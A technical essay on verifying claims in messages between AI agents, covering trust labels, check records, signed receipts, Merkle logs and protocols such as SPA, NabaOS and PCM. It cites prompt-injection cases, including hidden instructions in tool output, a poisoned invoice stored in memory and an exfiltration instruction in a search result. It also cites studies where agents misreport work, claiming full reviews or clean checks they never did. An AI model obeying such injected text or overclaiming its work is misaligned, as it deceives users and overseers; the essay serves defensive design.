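The main objection to these labels is that they can only move toward less trust. A language model mixes everything in its context, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes separating the sources again as an open research problem, so the cautious assumption is that every output depends on every input. If the tester reads one outside web page in the morning, everything it reports in the afternoon is labelled untrusted, including the test results, and the labels no longer help the release agent tell good claims from bad ones.

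Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks such as handling email and making payments, in which attackers hide instructions in the text that tools return. With no attack under way, turning on the labels cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. About half of all trials ended because the label check rejected the plan. Many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data, as when a user asks it to pay an invoice that arrived by email.

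In this test, the labels added very little security. SPA writes its whole plan before it runs any tool, so text that arrives later can't change the plan. With that protection alone, only four of 949 attacks succeeded, and the labels stopped those four.

One reply is to label each claim by its own sources. The tester's first claim, c1, rests on the test run, so a web page the tester read earlier should not count against that claim. But the page might still have influenced how the model interpreted the log. This hardly matters for c1, because the runtime copied the exit code. When the model has to interpret something, the designer can pass the cited sources to a separate model call that sees nothing else. SPA already handles outside text this way, using a second model that has no tools and receives only the inputs for the current step.

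*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier, more permissive approach that estimates which inputs influenced an output and passes on only those inputs' labels. This approach loses fewer claims, but a wrong estimate lets untrusted content through with a clean label.

Another reply is to let labels rise only after a check. For the customer's email, the runtime could run a fixed query for that customer's requests in the gateway logs. If it finds none in the past 90 days, a new claim can be based on the query result and take the query's higher trust level, while the email stays untrusted. Under the strict rule, even this claim would inherit the email's label, because the email prompted the query. The designer therefore has to approve the query in advance as one that may raise a label. Having another model read the email and approve it would be unsafe, because the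 sender could have written the email to deceive that model too.

Girrens and Wang suggest that finer labels and checked increases could recover the lost tasks, but they have not tested either. Both seem worth building into a message format, because without them a person would probably have to override the labels for most releases.

### Tracking influence across sessions and paraphrases

An agent may store untrusted text and act on it later. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday asks it to pay the invoice. SPA stores each result with its label. On Tuesday the planning model sees only a description of the stored result, and SPA retrieves the value during execution with Monday's label still attached. Rewording the text cannot remove the label, because the label depends on the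 steps that produced the text.

To test this, Girrens and Wang split the AgentDojo tasks into sequences of two to five requests. With labels on, later plans retrieved an earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where the agent had stored one, or 73.4% if cases where it had stored nothing are included. The labels again cut task completion, from 62.5% to 35.3%. The test shows little about delayed attacks, because attacks succeeded in only 0.6% of runs even when the planning model could read the stored values and no labels applied. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that this type of attack hardly tests memory.

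SPA's labels also can't show whether untrusted text affected the result. Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint searches the agent's logs after a run for signs of actual influence. The user lists the tools that bring in untrusted content and the sensitive actions to audit. For each of these actions, NeuroTaint traces back to the untrusted content that could have reached it, including content that passed through memory in an earlier session.

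It then tries a series of tests, starting with the one that needs the least computation. It looks for a unique marker that it planted in the source, then for overlapping wording. Next it compares meanings using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Comparing a long page as a whole can miss a short instruction, so it also compares the page piece by piece.

Sometimes a source changes what an agent does even though none of the source's words appear in the agent's output. In one example, a poisoned search result tells the agent to send its findings to an outside address before it runs any code. If the text comparisons find nothing, NeuroTaint uses a language model to predict whether the agent would have taken the same action if the search result had been neutral. This prediction is weaker evidence than rerunning the agent.

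Cai and colleagues created a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios involve real influence from an untrusted source. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, an earlier label-based system, detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms, because it largely treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action as evidence of influence. In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, the source's meaning had faded through repeated paraphrasing or delayed retrieval from memory. Most of its false alarms came from text on the same topic as the source, or from facts the model could have supplied without the source.

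The comparison favours NeuroTaint because Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of influence they had designed NeuroTaint to detect. The two systems performed almost identically on two existing security benchmarks, which measure whether an action was unsafe, not what influenced it. FIDES also has a different purpose, which is to block actions while the agent is running.

A designer could register sending a message to another agent as one of the actions NeuroTaint audits. NeuroTaint could then flag a record whose text shows the influence of a web page missing from its source tag. The audit adds about a quarter of a second per execution on average. Because it runs after the message is sent, it is better suited to finding agents that leave out sources than to stopping a particular message.

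### Attributing sentences automatically

Since senders may tag their claims wrongly or not at all, software could try to work out the sources from the text. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that does this for every sentence an agent writes. The service runs alongside the agent and needs no access to the model's internals. The possible sources are the system prompt, the user's prompt, web content, tool results, earlier conversation, memory and the model itself.

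LMLineage attributes each sentence to the input document containing the passage closest to it in meaning. It uses the similarity score as its confidence in that source and assigns the remainder to the model's own knowledge. For example, if the user's prompt scores 0.72, the model's own knowledge gets 0.28.

Hou and colleagues' method, which compares one passage per document, averaged 73% accuracy. When they instead compared each output sentence with every input sentence, the average was 50%. A web page may have thousands of sentences and a user's prompt only three, so the page often contained the closest match by chance.

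The test used only 63 to 70 Chinese sentences from each of three models. The software had to identify whether each sentence came from the user's prompt, the web or the model, and it was right for 66% to 79% of them, depending on the model. Accuracy was highest for GPT-4o-mini, but it fell from 79% on single questions to between 55% and 63% in sessions of 3 to 40 turns. The confidence scores differed from the actual accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average, so they were little use for telling which source was right.

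Similarity is also a poor guide to whether a source supports a claim. "The billing service still calls the endpoint" and "the billing service no longer calls the endpoint" contradict each other, but they share nearly all their words and may well get similar embeddings. At this accuracy, LMLineage can't replace a tag that the sender fills in and the runtime confirms, but it could serve as a second check that takes little compute. If a record cites a web page but its text most resembles the user's own prompt, the judge has a reason to open the page.

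## Recording how each claim was checked

A source tag shows where a claim came from, but an agent can cite a source without checking the claim. The check field records what someone did to find out whether the claim is true. It needs the method, who or what ran the check, the version it ran on, the time, the result, and a pointer to the full record.

### What goes into the check field

If one of these details is missing, a real check can seem to support a claim that it never tested. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Often the agent had done real work and run a real check. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check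 had passed for an older commit and the new build had not started. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line giving the number of files checked, then announced "All clean", although a later run found a formatting error. A third agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

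Recording the commit would have shown that the health check was outdated, and a pointer to the filtered output would have let the user see that it contained no verdict. The plugin report also needed the criterion, the exact statement that the check tested. W3C's *Evaluation and Report Language (EARL) 1.0 Schema*, a vocabulary for exchanging results between web accessibility tools, lists the criterion alongside the tester, the thing tested and the result.

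A criterion is often narrower than the claim. The tester's second claim, c2, is that no other service calls the endpoint, but its search tested only whether the repositories contain the address as text. A fuller check field for c2 makes the difference visible:

```json
"check": {
  "method": "execution",
  "criterion": "No repository contains the text '/v1/invoices'.",
  "run_by": "tester-runtime",
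  "subject": "snapshot 5512 of the 41 repositories",
  "covered": "38 of 41",
  "result": "undetermined",
  "reason": "incomplete",
  "record": "call44"
}
```

The neighbouring `checked_at` field still holds the time. The runtime can fill in all of this because it ran the search. When a person or a model gives a verdict, the runtime can record who gave it and what material they saw, but the verdict is still an opinion. The pointer leads to the runtime's log. A receiver that doesn't trust the runtime's operator will need a receipt, which is a signed record of the call.

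### Ranking the methods

The table lists five methods, from strongest to weakest.

| Method | What a pass shows | What it can miss | In the release example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, or re-execution by the receiver | The procedure gives the stated result | Anything the procedure doesn't test | The release agent runs the test suite again at commit 4e7a91c |
| Comparison with a source record | The stated value matches the recorded one | An error in the record | A program compares the reported exit code with the log |
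| Quotation match | The quoted words are in the document | Whether the words are true, current or relevant | A program finds the sentence about September in the blog post |
| A second model's opinion | Another model found no fault | Errors that both models make | A reviewer model judges the search adequate |
| The sender's own review | The sender found no fault | Whatever the sender overlooked the first time | The tester writes "double-checked" |

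A program can run the top three methods, and anyone with the same inputs can repeat them, while the bottom two depend on judgement. The right method still depends on the claim. For example, a quotation match is enough for a claim about what a post says.

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) has a similar scale, with code execution at the top and the model's own knowledge at the bottom. The middle levels are kinds of source, with academic papers ranked above official documentation and web pages. A message format should record the checking method separately from the source, because an agent can read an excellent paper carelessly.

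*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared running checks on work with reading a record of it. In both setups, gpt-5.6-luna chose the best of five attempts at each of 36 computing tasks, all of which had a mix of successful and failed attempts. When the model scored the recorded attempts, it picked a successful one on 24 tasks. When separate copies of the model worked out what each task required, ran checks on the delivered files and reviewed the evidence, they succeeded on 30. The comparison somewhat favours the second setup, which could leave several attempts tied for first place and got credit if any of them was right.

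A second model's opinion can still be useful. In *Pramāṇa*, Kadaboina (2026) gave reviewer models 100 short programs, each in a reference version and a version with a planted bug. By majority vote, three Anthropic models caught 98% of the planted bugs but flagged 27% of the reference versions. Some of those flags were correct, because the reference programs had bugs that their tests had missed. Kadaboina also chose the prompts using some of the same problems, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. When one small model reviewed each program three times at its least random setting, it gave the same verdict each time. The check field should therefore name the model behind each opinion, or a receiver may count one opinion three times. Different models can also share errors. Kadaboina cites a study of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed about 60% of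 the time.

The evidence on self-review is less encouraging. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared ten agents' checks of their own first complete solutions to command-line tasks with the official test results. The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time but detected only 61% of the wrong solutions. When an agent found no error, its solution was correct 52% of the time. These averages imply that about 31% of all the first solutions were correct, so a clean self-check raised the probability of a correct solution by about 21 percentage points. The probability after a clean check would be higher on easier tasks.

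In many of these self-checks, the agent ran something, such as tests it had written itself. Execution therefore belongs at the top of the table only if the sender didn't choose an easy test. In Sun and colleagues' system, the model that writes the final requirements is given the task but not the agent's work or report, so the agent can't narrow the goal to "the provided tests pass". In the release example, the company should set the test command in advance, and the runtime should record when a sender uses a different one.

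An agent's report of failure deserves more trust than its report of success. When the agents in Luo and colleagues' study reported an error, they were right 93% of the time. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, found the same pattern in the coding agents' final reports. The records contradicted nine of the reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. A receiver can usually act on a self-reported failure without repeating the check.

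### Why two results are not enough

If c2 could only be marked "passed" or "failed", either result would mislead the release agent. It would go ahead after "passed" and look for a caller that may not exist after "failed". If c2 is marked "undetermined", the agent can see that the useful next step is to search the remaining three repositories.

A program can assign the result by a fixed rule. If a search covers s of n repositories and finds m matches, the result is

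- failed, if m > 0;
- passed, if m = 0 and s = n;
- undetermined, if m = 0 and s < n.

One match is enough to fail the criterion, however little the search covered, but only a complete search can pass it.

If a check malfunctions, its result is also undetermined. A test command may return an error because a test failed or because the machine ran out of disk space, and only a failed test counts against the code. Sun and colleagues' software discards the evidence from any check that crashes, times out or returns malformed output. The researchers also separate evidence in the log from evidence in the delivered files or system, and a log entry can't show whether a condition about the system's current state is met. Under that rule, an old health check in the log can't confirm that the new build is running.

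SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering before it reaches users, has a check record that lists the verifier, the time, the hash of the software, the policy applied, the evidence used and a result of either PASSED or FAILED. Those two results suit a decision to accept or refuse a package, but a message between agents also has to help the receiver decide what to do next.

Model judges tend to confuse the three results. According to *LLMpedia* (2026), a judge without an explicit rule treats evidence that doesn't mention a claim as evidence against it, and so marks too many claims as false. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that judges too rarely give verdicts that favour neither side, even when their instructions allow them. Software can correct part of this by replacing a model's verdict with "unknown" when the verdict cites no valid evidence, as *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026)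 does. That paper also instructs the model to treat evidence from before the latest change as unknown.

The record of an undetermined result also needs to include the reason. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tells its verifier to state what it could not check and why. Scale AI's benchmark for clinical agents separates cases with missing evidence from cases where the evidence is complete but supports more than one reading. More searching helps only when evidence is missing. The labels "incomplete", "did not run" and "conflicting" would cover the main reasons in the claim record.

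### Pramana's four kinds of claim

Kadaboina's Pramana is a format that extends A2A and MCP and gives each kind of claim its own check. The name is a term from classical Indian philosophy for a means of valid knowledge. Anyone who can reach a claim's source can run Pramana's `verify` operation, which returns VERIFIED, REJECTED or UNVERIFIABLE.

| Type | What the claim rests on | What `verify` does | Same result every time? |
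|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | An observation or a structured record | Fetches the record and compares the value | Yes |
| Citation | A passage in a source | Fetches the source, compares its hash and looks for the excerpt | Yes |
| Inference | Earlier claims and a named rule | Applies the rule to the premises again | Only if a program applies the rule |
| Analogy | Similarity to a known case | Computes the similarity again | Only with a fixed formula |

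Checking measurements and citations involves no model, so the same claim and source always give the same result. Checking an inference is equally repeatable if a rule engine or theorem prover does it. If a language model judges the inference, the result may change between runs, even at the least random setting. Kadaboina attributes this to rounding differences when hardware processes requests in batches, variation in which parts of a model handle a request, and unannounced updates by the provider.

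In these cases, Pramana records the premises, the named rule, the model, its verdict and the time, so an auditor can replay the check by putting the same question to the model again. If the answer differs, the replay doesn't show which of the two was right.

A claim of the analogy type can be marked VERIFIED even when the two cases are barely similar. Suppose the release agent claims that this removal resembles last year's removal of another endpoint, which caused no trouble. If the claim includes a similarity score, `verify` recomputes the score and checks that the two scores roughly agree. If it includes no score, `verify` returns VERIFIED as long as the computation produces any number, even one close to zero. Kadaboina advises regulated users to require a score and suggests a separate status for claims without one. An accurately reported score of 0.1 would still come back VERIFIED, so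 the receiver also needs to set a minimum score.

`verify` can reject accurate citations, because it must reject any citation whose source's hash has changed since the sender retrieved it. If someone corrected a typo elsewhere on the page, `verify` would reject a quotation that was still accurate. "Undetermined" would be a better result in this case, unless the runtime kept a copy of the original page.

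Pramana has no type for absence. The tester could report c2 as a measurement, "the search returned 0 matches", and `verify` would confirm the number even though the search left out three repositories. The format also doesn't yet cover inferences from two other agents' measurements, which the release agent has to make whenever it combines several reports.

Kadaboina used a model checker, a program that works through every state a small model of a system can reach, and found no rule violations in 38,563 states. The rules cover a claim's life cycle, for example that a claim reaches a final result at most once. The check did not test whether `verify` works with real sources, and the published worked example uses simulated sources.

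### The record of a decision and the decision itself

In that example, an insurer's agent assigns an applicant to the second pricing tier. A measurement claim gives the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, credit score and claims history, which `verify` compares with the file. An inference claim applies the insurer's rule, which requires a ratio below 0.40, a credit score of at least 700 and no claims in three years. A citation claim points to the policy that contains the rule.

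If all three are VERIFIED, the agent used the recorded figures and followed the written rule. New York's insurance regulator also expects such criteria to have a rational and statistically significant relationship with the insured risk. The three records can't establish that, so someone would have to study how much the insurer pays out to customers in each tier.

The same distinction applies to c3, the claim that the change is safe to release. Suppose the company's rule allows a release if the full test suite passes and no repository contains the removed address. A program can apply this rule to c1 and c2, but it can't approve the release while c2 is undetermined. If the tester then searches the last three repositories and finds nothing, the program approves the release, and the record correctly shows that the rule was followed. The release could still break a service that assembles the address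 while running. The company can judge how good the rule is only from its history of incidents, by checking how often releases that satisfied the rule caused trouble.

### When the sender writes "checked"

Without a runtime record, the receiver has only the sender's account of what it checked. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how reliable such accounts are. Their OverclaimBench has five file-review tasks, three on code and two on documents, each with 100 to 519 files. They ran 12 models 20 times on each task and asked each agent how it had scoped its review. One model refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. None of the tasks involved broken tools or missing files.

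A program measured what each agent had read by searching its tool results for lines that appeared in only one file. One such line counted the file as opened. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. A judge model compared the agents' reports on these incomplete reviews with the measurements and found 80.4% of the reports misleading. About 53% claimed a complete review, and a further 27.5% didn't disclose the unread files.

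In one task, which closely resembles the release example, the agent had to decide whether a payments service with 221 files was ready for release. In one run, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 files but reported that it had read all 221, "not a sample". It missed a defect planted in one of the 46 files it hadn't opened. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model. Stating the criterion would have made clear that this check could establish only that every file compiles.

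Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. Runs that reported a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. The runs that opened every file still missed defects partly because they did not always read what they opened, and nearly 18% of them read less than half of the lines. Even a true statement that every file was opened is therefore weak evidence that there are no defects.

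Smyth and colleagues also tested whether splitting up the work helps. In 1,200 further runs with six of the models, they either required or prohibited delegation to subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts and directs.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
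| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation made the reviews better, and it reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, by these figures, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a gap remained, the main agent was less likely to disclose it. Part of the reason may be that a main agent knows what its subagents read only from their reports, so its statement about coverage is partly secondhand. A runtime that logs every subagent's tool calls can calculate the coverage directly.

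These rates shouldn't be applied to every kind of report. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, which they made demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have put that model at a disadvantage. The judge's verdicts were stable, with all eight repeated judgements agreeing in 91% of the incomplete runs.

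In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) rechecked ten announcements from a live system that a code fix was in place, and four failed the check at the stated file. Two of the fixes were in a different file, and one was in a file of the same name in another directory. The fourth failure could not be reproduced because nobody had written down the rule behind the verdict, so whoever rechecks a claim has to record the criterion too. Lei and Lei run the announcing agent themselves, and ten claims are far too few to estimate a general rate.

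Where no program can calculate the result, a second model can compare the report with the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that looks for the kinds of false claim they had seen in real reports. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. GPT-6 Astra, the model underlying the detector, found only 60% when it was given the same log and just asked to look for unfaithful claims.

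## Proving that a check took place with receipts and signed logs

The tester's message could carry a valid digital signature and still be false. A signature shows that whoever holds a certain key signed exactly this text, but the release agent needs to know whether the tester did the work and reported it correctly. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) points out that a lying agent with its own key will sign the lie. *RFC 9943* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), a proposed internet standard for registers of signed statements about software, likewise warns that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer".

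A receipt signed by the runtime that executed the check is better evidence. The receiver also needs to know that nobody has changed or deleted the receipt since, and that it names the right agent.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length value, and for modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. To sign a text, the signer combines its hash with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. An HMAC is a simpler kind of signature that uses one secret key for both signing and checking, so anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one.

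Signing each record separately doesn't stop the runtime's operator from deleting the record of a failed test. An append-only log makes deletions detectable by joining all the records in a Merkle tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, specify such trees for the public logs of website certificates. The log's software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left. A log of seven records, r0 to r6, looks like this:

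```
            root
          /       \
      k               l
    /   \           /   \
  g       h       i       j
 / \     / \     / \      |
a   b   c   d   e   f     r6
|   |   |   |   |   |
r0  r1  r2  r3  r4  r5
```

Suppose r3 is the record of the tester's test run. To prove that r3 is in the log, the runtime sends it with the three hashes c, g and l. The receiver then computes

- d = H(0, r3)
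- h = H(1, c, d)
- k = H(1, g, h)
- root = H(1, k, l)

and compares the result with the root that the log's operator signed. The 0 and 1 mark records and inner hashes so that nobody can pass off one as the other. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. Such proofs stay short because each additional hash doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so a log of a million records needs only 20. A similar proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, which exposes deletions to anyone who kept the older root.

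Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator can still show different logs to different people. Outside witnesses reduce this risk if they countersign a root only when it is consistent with the roots they have already seen. Inclusion proofs also don't reveal missing records. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes an operator who returns only ten of twenty matching records, all of which pass every check.

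### Whose name is on the record

A log that nobody has altered may have been wrong from the start. In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) found this in a system they had built for clinical research. Each agent ran in its own container, and all messages went through a relay that enforced the permitted routes and kept an audit ledger. After the system had passed its own tests, Alzahrani and Alaskar assumed that an attacker controlled one of the agents, the worker, and tried twelve kinds of attack 100 times each.

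The relay blocked all 500 attempts to get around it or break its routing rules. But it took the sender's identity from the message's content, so in all 100 forgery attempts, the worker's messages entered the ledger under the name of another agent, the reviewer. Anyone investigating an incident would have blamed the reviewer and examined the wrong model and prompt.

The researchers then gave each agent its own credential and had the relay identify the sender from it. With this change and tighter access rules, the relay blocked all 1,200 attempts. It also logged each refused request under the credential of the agent that made it. The new relay needed about 80 more lines of code and added roughly 0.23 milliseconds to each message. The attacker was a script, and the system had only two agents and no language model, so the results show what a compromised agent could do but don't measure how often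 one would try it.

The `from` field in the release message has the same weakness. The runtime should fill it in from the credential the tester used to connect, regardless of what name the model writes.

### Comparing claims with receipts in NabaOS

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, which uses receipts to find false statements in an agent's answers. It works in three steps:

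1. After each tool call, the runtime writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, key facts such as names and prices, and the time. It signs the receipt with an HMAC key that the model never sees.
2. The model gets the output and the receipt's identifier. It writes its answer and tags each claim with a kind and with the receipt that supports it.
3. A program called the verification engine looks up each receipt and compares it with the claim.

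The tag determines what the engine checks. If the model says a claim comes directly from a tool's output, the engine compares the claim's counts and facts with that output. For an inference, it checks only that the premises appear in a receipt. For a claim from an outside source, it checks only that the agent fetched the source. A claim of absence passes if the cited call returned nothing, so c2 would pass, as it would in Pramana, unless the receipt also recorded what the search covered.

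Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 made-up scenarios in four languages. Of these, 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 for each type of error, and 600 had none. The table compares NabaOS with a classifier that judges an answer from features of its text. This classifier was the best of the alternatives on every type of error.

| Planted error | Detected by NabaOS | Detected by the text classifier |
|---|---|---|
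| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% | 71% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% | 72% |
| A false claim that nothing was found | 91.3% | 60% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% | 58% |

NabaOS raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, which matches the average across languages but not the average across types, which is 87%. Both averages should equal the overall rate, because the types are all the same size and so are the language groups.

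Checking whether a receipt exists should work every time, so the invented calls that went undetected were probably missed earlier, when software links a sentence to a receipt. This linking is harder in some languages. For example, Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousand, and the engine sometimes misread them.

The engine also depends on the model's tags. Between 85% and 92% of answers included them, depending on the model, and NabaOS treated the rest as having no evidence. If a model labels its guesses as tool output, the check for inferences can miss them, though the search for invented calls is unaffected. If a tool returns wrong data, that data still gets a valid receipt.

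The published signature formula covers the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. It omits the extracted facts and the number of results, although the paper's text describes the number of results as protected. Someone able to edit stored receipts could change that number without invalidating the signature, so designers should sign the whole receipt.

### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

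NabaOS suits a company that runs both the agent and the engine, because the engine needs the secret key. Ghosh designed Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM) to let any receiver check the evidence with a public key. The agents have no signing keys at all. A separate service, the attesting signer, holds the keys and keeps a Merkle log that the agents can't write to. If the tester used PCM, a test report would go through these steps:

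1. The tester asks the signer for permission to run the tests. The signer records its decision and a protected fingerprint of the command.
2. An executor outside the tester's control runs the command and reports the result to the signer, which records it as attested. If the tester runs the command itself, the signer records the result as self-reported.
3. The tester writes its message and attaches the relevant records with their inclusion proofs. The signer signs the message in the tester's name and adds the time and a number that it uses only once.
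4. The release agent's software checks the signature, the proofs and the records.

The signer decides whether a result counts as attested based on who reported it, so a tester can't change that decision by writing "attested" into its own result.

Each claim gets one of three results. A claim is "proven" if an attested record establishes exactly what it states. It is "unproven" if it has no evidence, if only the agent's own report supports it, or if its records show less than it states, such as an attempt to connect to a server that the agent claims to have reached. It has "failed" if it is malformed, if its proofs don't check out or if none of its records match. These results correspond closely to passed, undetermined and failed in the claim record. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, all 60 became unproven, so losing the evidence doesn't make an honest sender look like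 a liar. The receiver should treat an unproven claim as testimony.

PCM can express only four types of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a host, and that it wrote a file. It has no type for c2 or c3. The rules for each type are strict. For example, some commands report success whether or not the tests pass, so PCM accepts only test commands that begin with one of 42 listed phrases. The list includes `make test` but not the tester's `make test-all`, so c1 would fail until the company renamed its command. The company also has to set the test command in advance.

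Permission to act travels in a separate part of the message, the grant. Every chain of grants starts with a named person who approved its exact terms, and whoever passes a grant on can only narrow it. Suppose a manager allows the release agent to deploy commit 4e7a91c to at most 20 servers until 18:00. The release agent may let a helper deploy the same commit to at most 5 servers until 17:00. It can't allow 30 servers, a later deadline or a different commit. If S(g) is the set of requests that grant g allows, a chain from the manager's grant g₀ to the last grant gₙ must satisfy

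S(gₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ S(g₁) ⊆ S(g₀).

The signer checks this before it signs each grant, and the receiver checks the whole chain again. In a test that simulated a faulty signer, the receivers rejected all 11 grants that it should not have signed. PCM has no way to revoke a grant, so the signer limits the first grant in a chain to 24 hours.

The receiver can do all of this offline because it already holds the public keys it trusts. It keeps a record of messages it has accepted so that nobody can reuse one. Checking takes about a millisecond. A message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, which is 7 to 13 times its size without the proof, but the receiving model never has to read the evidence. The sender may have to wait about a second for the signer to sign a root that covers the latest records.

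### 712 false messages

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from runs in which software actually executed tests, fetched pages, wrote files and asked for approvals. The labels came from what had happened in each run, not from any verifier's verdict. By these labels, 712 messages were false, and these fell into 16 classes, including invented events, failures reported as successes, edited records and expired grants. For comparison, Ghosh modelled six deployed protocols from their specifications.

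| Protocol | What the receiver can check | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|---|
| A2A with signed Agent Cards | The sender's description of itself | 712 |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the addressee | 702 |
| RFC 9421 with replay checks | The sender's signature and whether the message is a repeat | 682 |
| SCITT, the design in RFC 9943 | Whether the cited records are in a trusted log | 550 |
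| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Whether a person authorised a purchase | 509 |
| AP2, another payment protocol | Whether a person authorised a purchase | 504 |
| PCM | Whether attested records match each claim, and whether the grants allow the request | 10 |

Knowing the sender's identity stopped very few false messages, because the sender was usually the one lying. SCITT caught records that were missing from the log, but it has no rule for deciding whether a genuine record supports a claim. The payment protocols caught most of the false approvals but none of the 450 lies about tests, hosts and files, which are outside their scope. Even a receiver that combined AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 accepted 365 false messages.

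PCM rejected 626, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. All ten relied on genuine records that were out of date. In five, the sender cited a test pass from before the code changed and the tests failed. In the other five, an agent had written a file twice and cited the first version.

Ghosh designed the protocol and also chose the classes of lie and the number of messages in each, so the 1.4% acceptance rate doesn't estimate how many false claims would get past PCM in practice. PCM accepted all ten messages in Ghosh's "freshness" category. If there had been 100 of them and everything else had stayed the same, the rate would have been about 12%.

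The choice of classes also affects the comparison. Many of the lies involve damaged log proofs or overstretched grants. PCM has rules against these, while some of the other protocols cannot express them. All the lies concern the four claims and the grants that PCM supports, so none resembles c2 or c3. The list also leaves out an agent that truthfully reports passing a pointless set of tests, as Ghosh acknowledges.

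Ghosh also used the benchmark to find and fix faults in the protocol. In the first full run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages, and 13 of those did not involve stale evidence. In some cases, a receiver that looked only at the overall verdict would have taken a person's approval of a $5 refund as approval of a $50 one. PCM can now compare the two amounts itself. After making the fixes, Ghosh added 47 messages and ran the test again, so the final figure partly reflects fixes for cases Ghosh had already seen.

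Ghosh did, however, write down the classes and four pass marks before the first run, though without a public timestamp, and reported that PCM missed two of the marks. It accepted some false messages when it should have accepted none, and 97.4% of honest claims came out as proven, short of the required 99%. Two honest claims failed because the website returned "page not found", which the executor logged as an error even though the agent had reached the host. PCM met the other two marks. All 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report stayed unproven, and two separately written verifiers gave the same result on all 926 messages. The rule against self-reports would hold for any mix of lies, as long as the signer and the executor are honest, so it is a better reason to adopt the design than the 1.4%.

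### PCM's declared non-goals

A PCM claim means only that something happened, and PCM is not meant to prove that a state is current. The tester's claim c1 partly avoids this problem because it names a fixed commit, whereas PCM's own claim about tests names only the command. For now, Ghosh advises receivers to refuse evidence that is too old or that predates the last change they know of. A receiver that has the file can also compare its hash with the one in the claim.

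Ghosh has designed two additions for a later version. The sender would have to include every record from its session since the cited call, so that the receiver could see any later failure. This would add about one kilobyte per record. The executor would also record which version of the code it tested. Even with both additions, the receiver wouldn't see a failure that another agent found in a separate session.

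PCM also doesn't try to prove that something is absent. The sender picks which records to disclose, so the tester could show a search that found nothing and leave out another that found a caller.

The third non-goal is verifying an agent's intentions. An agent controlled by an attacker can still make any request its grants allow, with valid evidence attached. The grants limit the damage, which is a good reason to keep them narrow and short-lived.

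### If the operator is dishonest

Whoever holds the signer's key can invent records, approvals and messages. Ghosh therefore recommends running the signer under a different user account, on a different machine or in a different organisation from the agents. NabaOS has the same weakness, and Figuera notes that its receipts do not protect against a compromised operator. This weakness matters mainly when the agents belong to different companies.

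Figuera's own protocol, Sello, moves the signing to the service that the agent calls. The service signs a receipt containing hashes of what it received and returned, encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor its operator has the service's key. If an outside company hosted the repositories, for example, that company could sign a receipt for the tester's search. Each receipt is smaller than half a kilobyte and takes about half a millisecond of computing time to create.

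An agent that calls no outside service leaves no such receipts, so Sello couldn't cover tests on the company's own machines. A service could also collude with the operator, and services have little reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. For now, a customer who doubts a supplier's runtime would do better to rerun the important checks or insist on a signer run by a third party.

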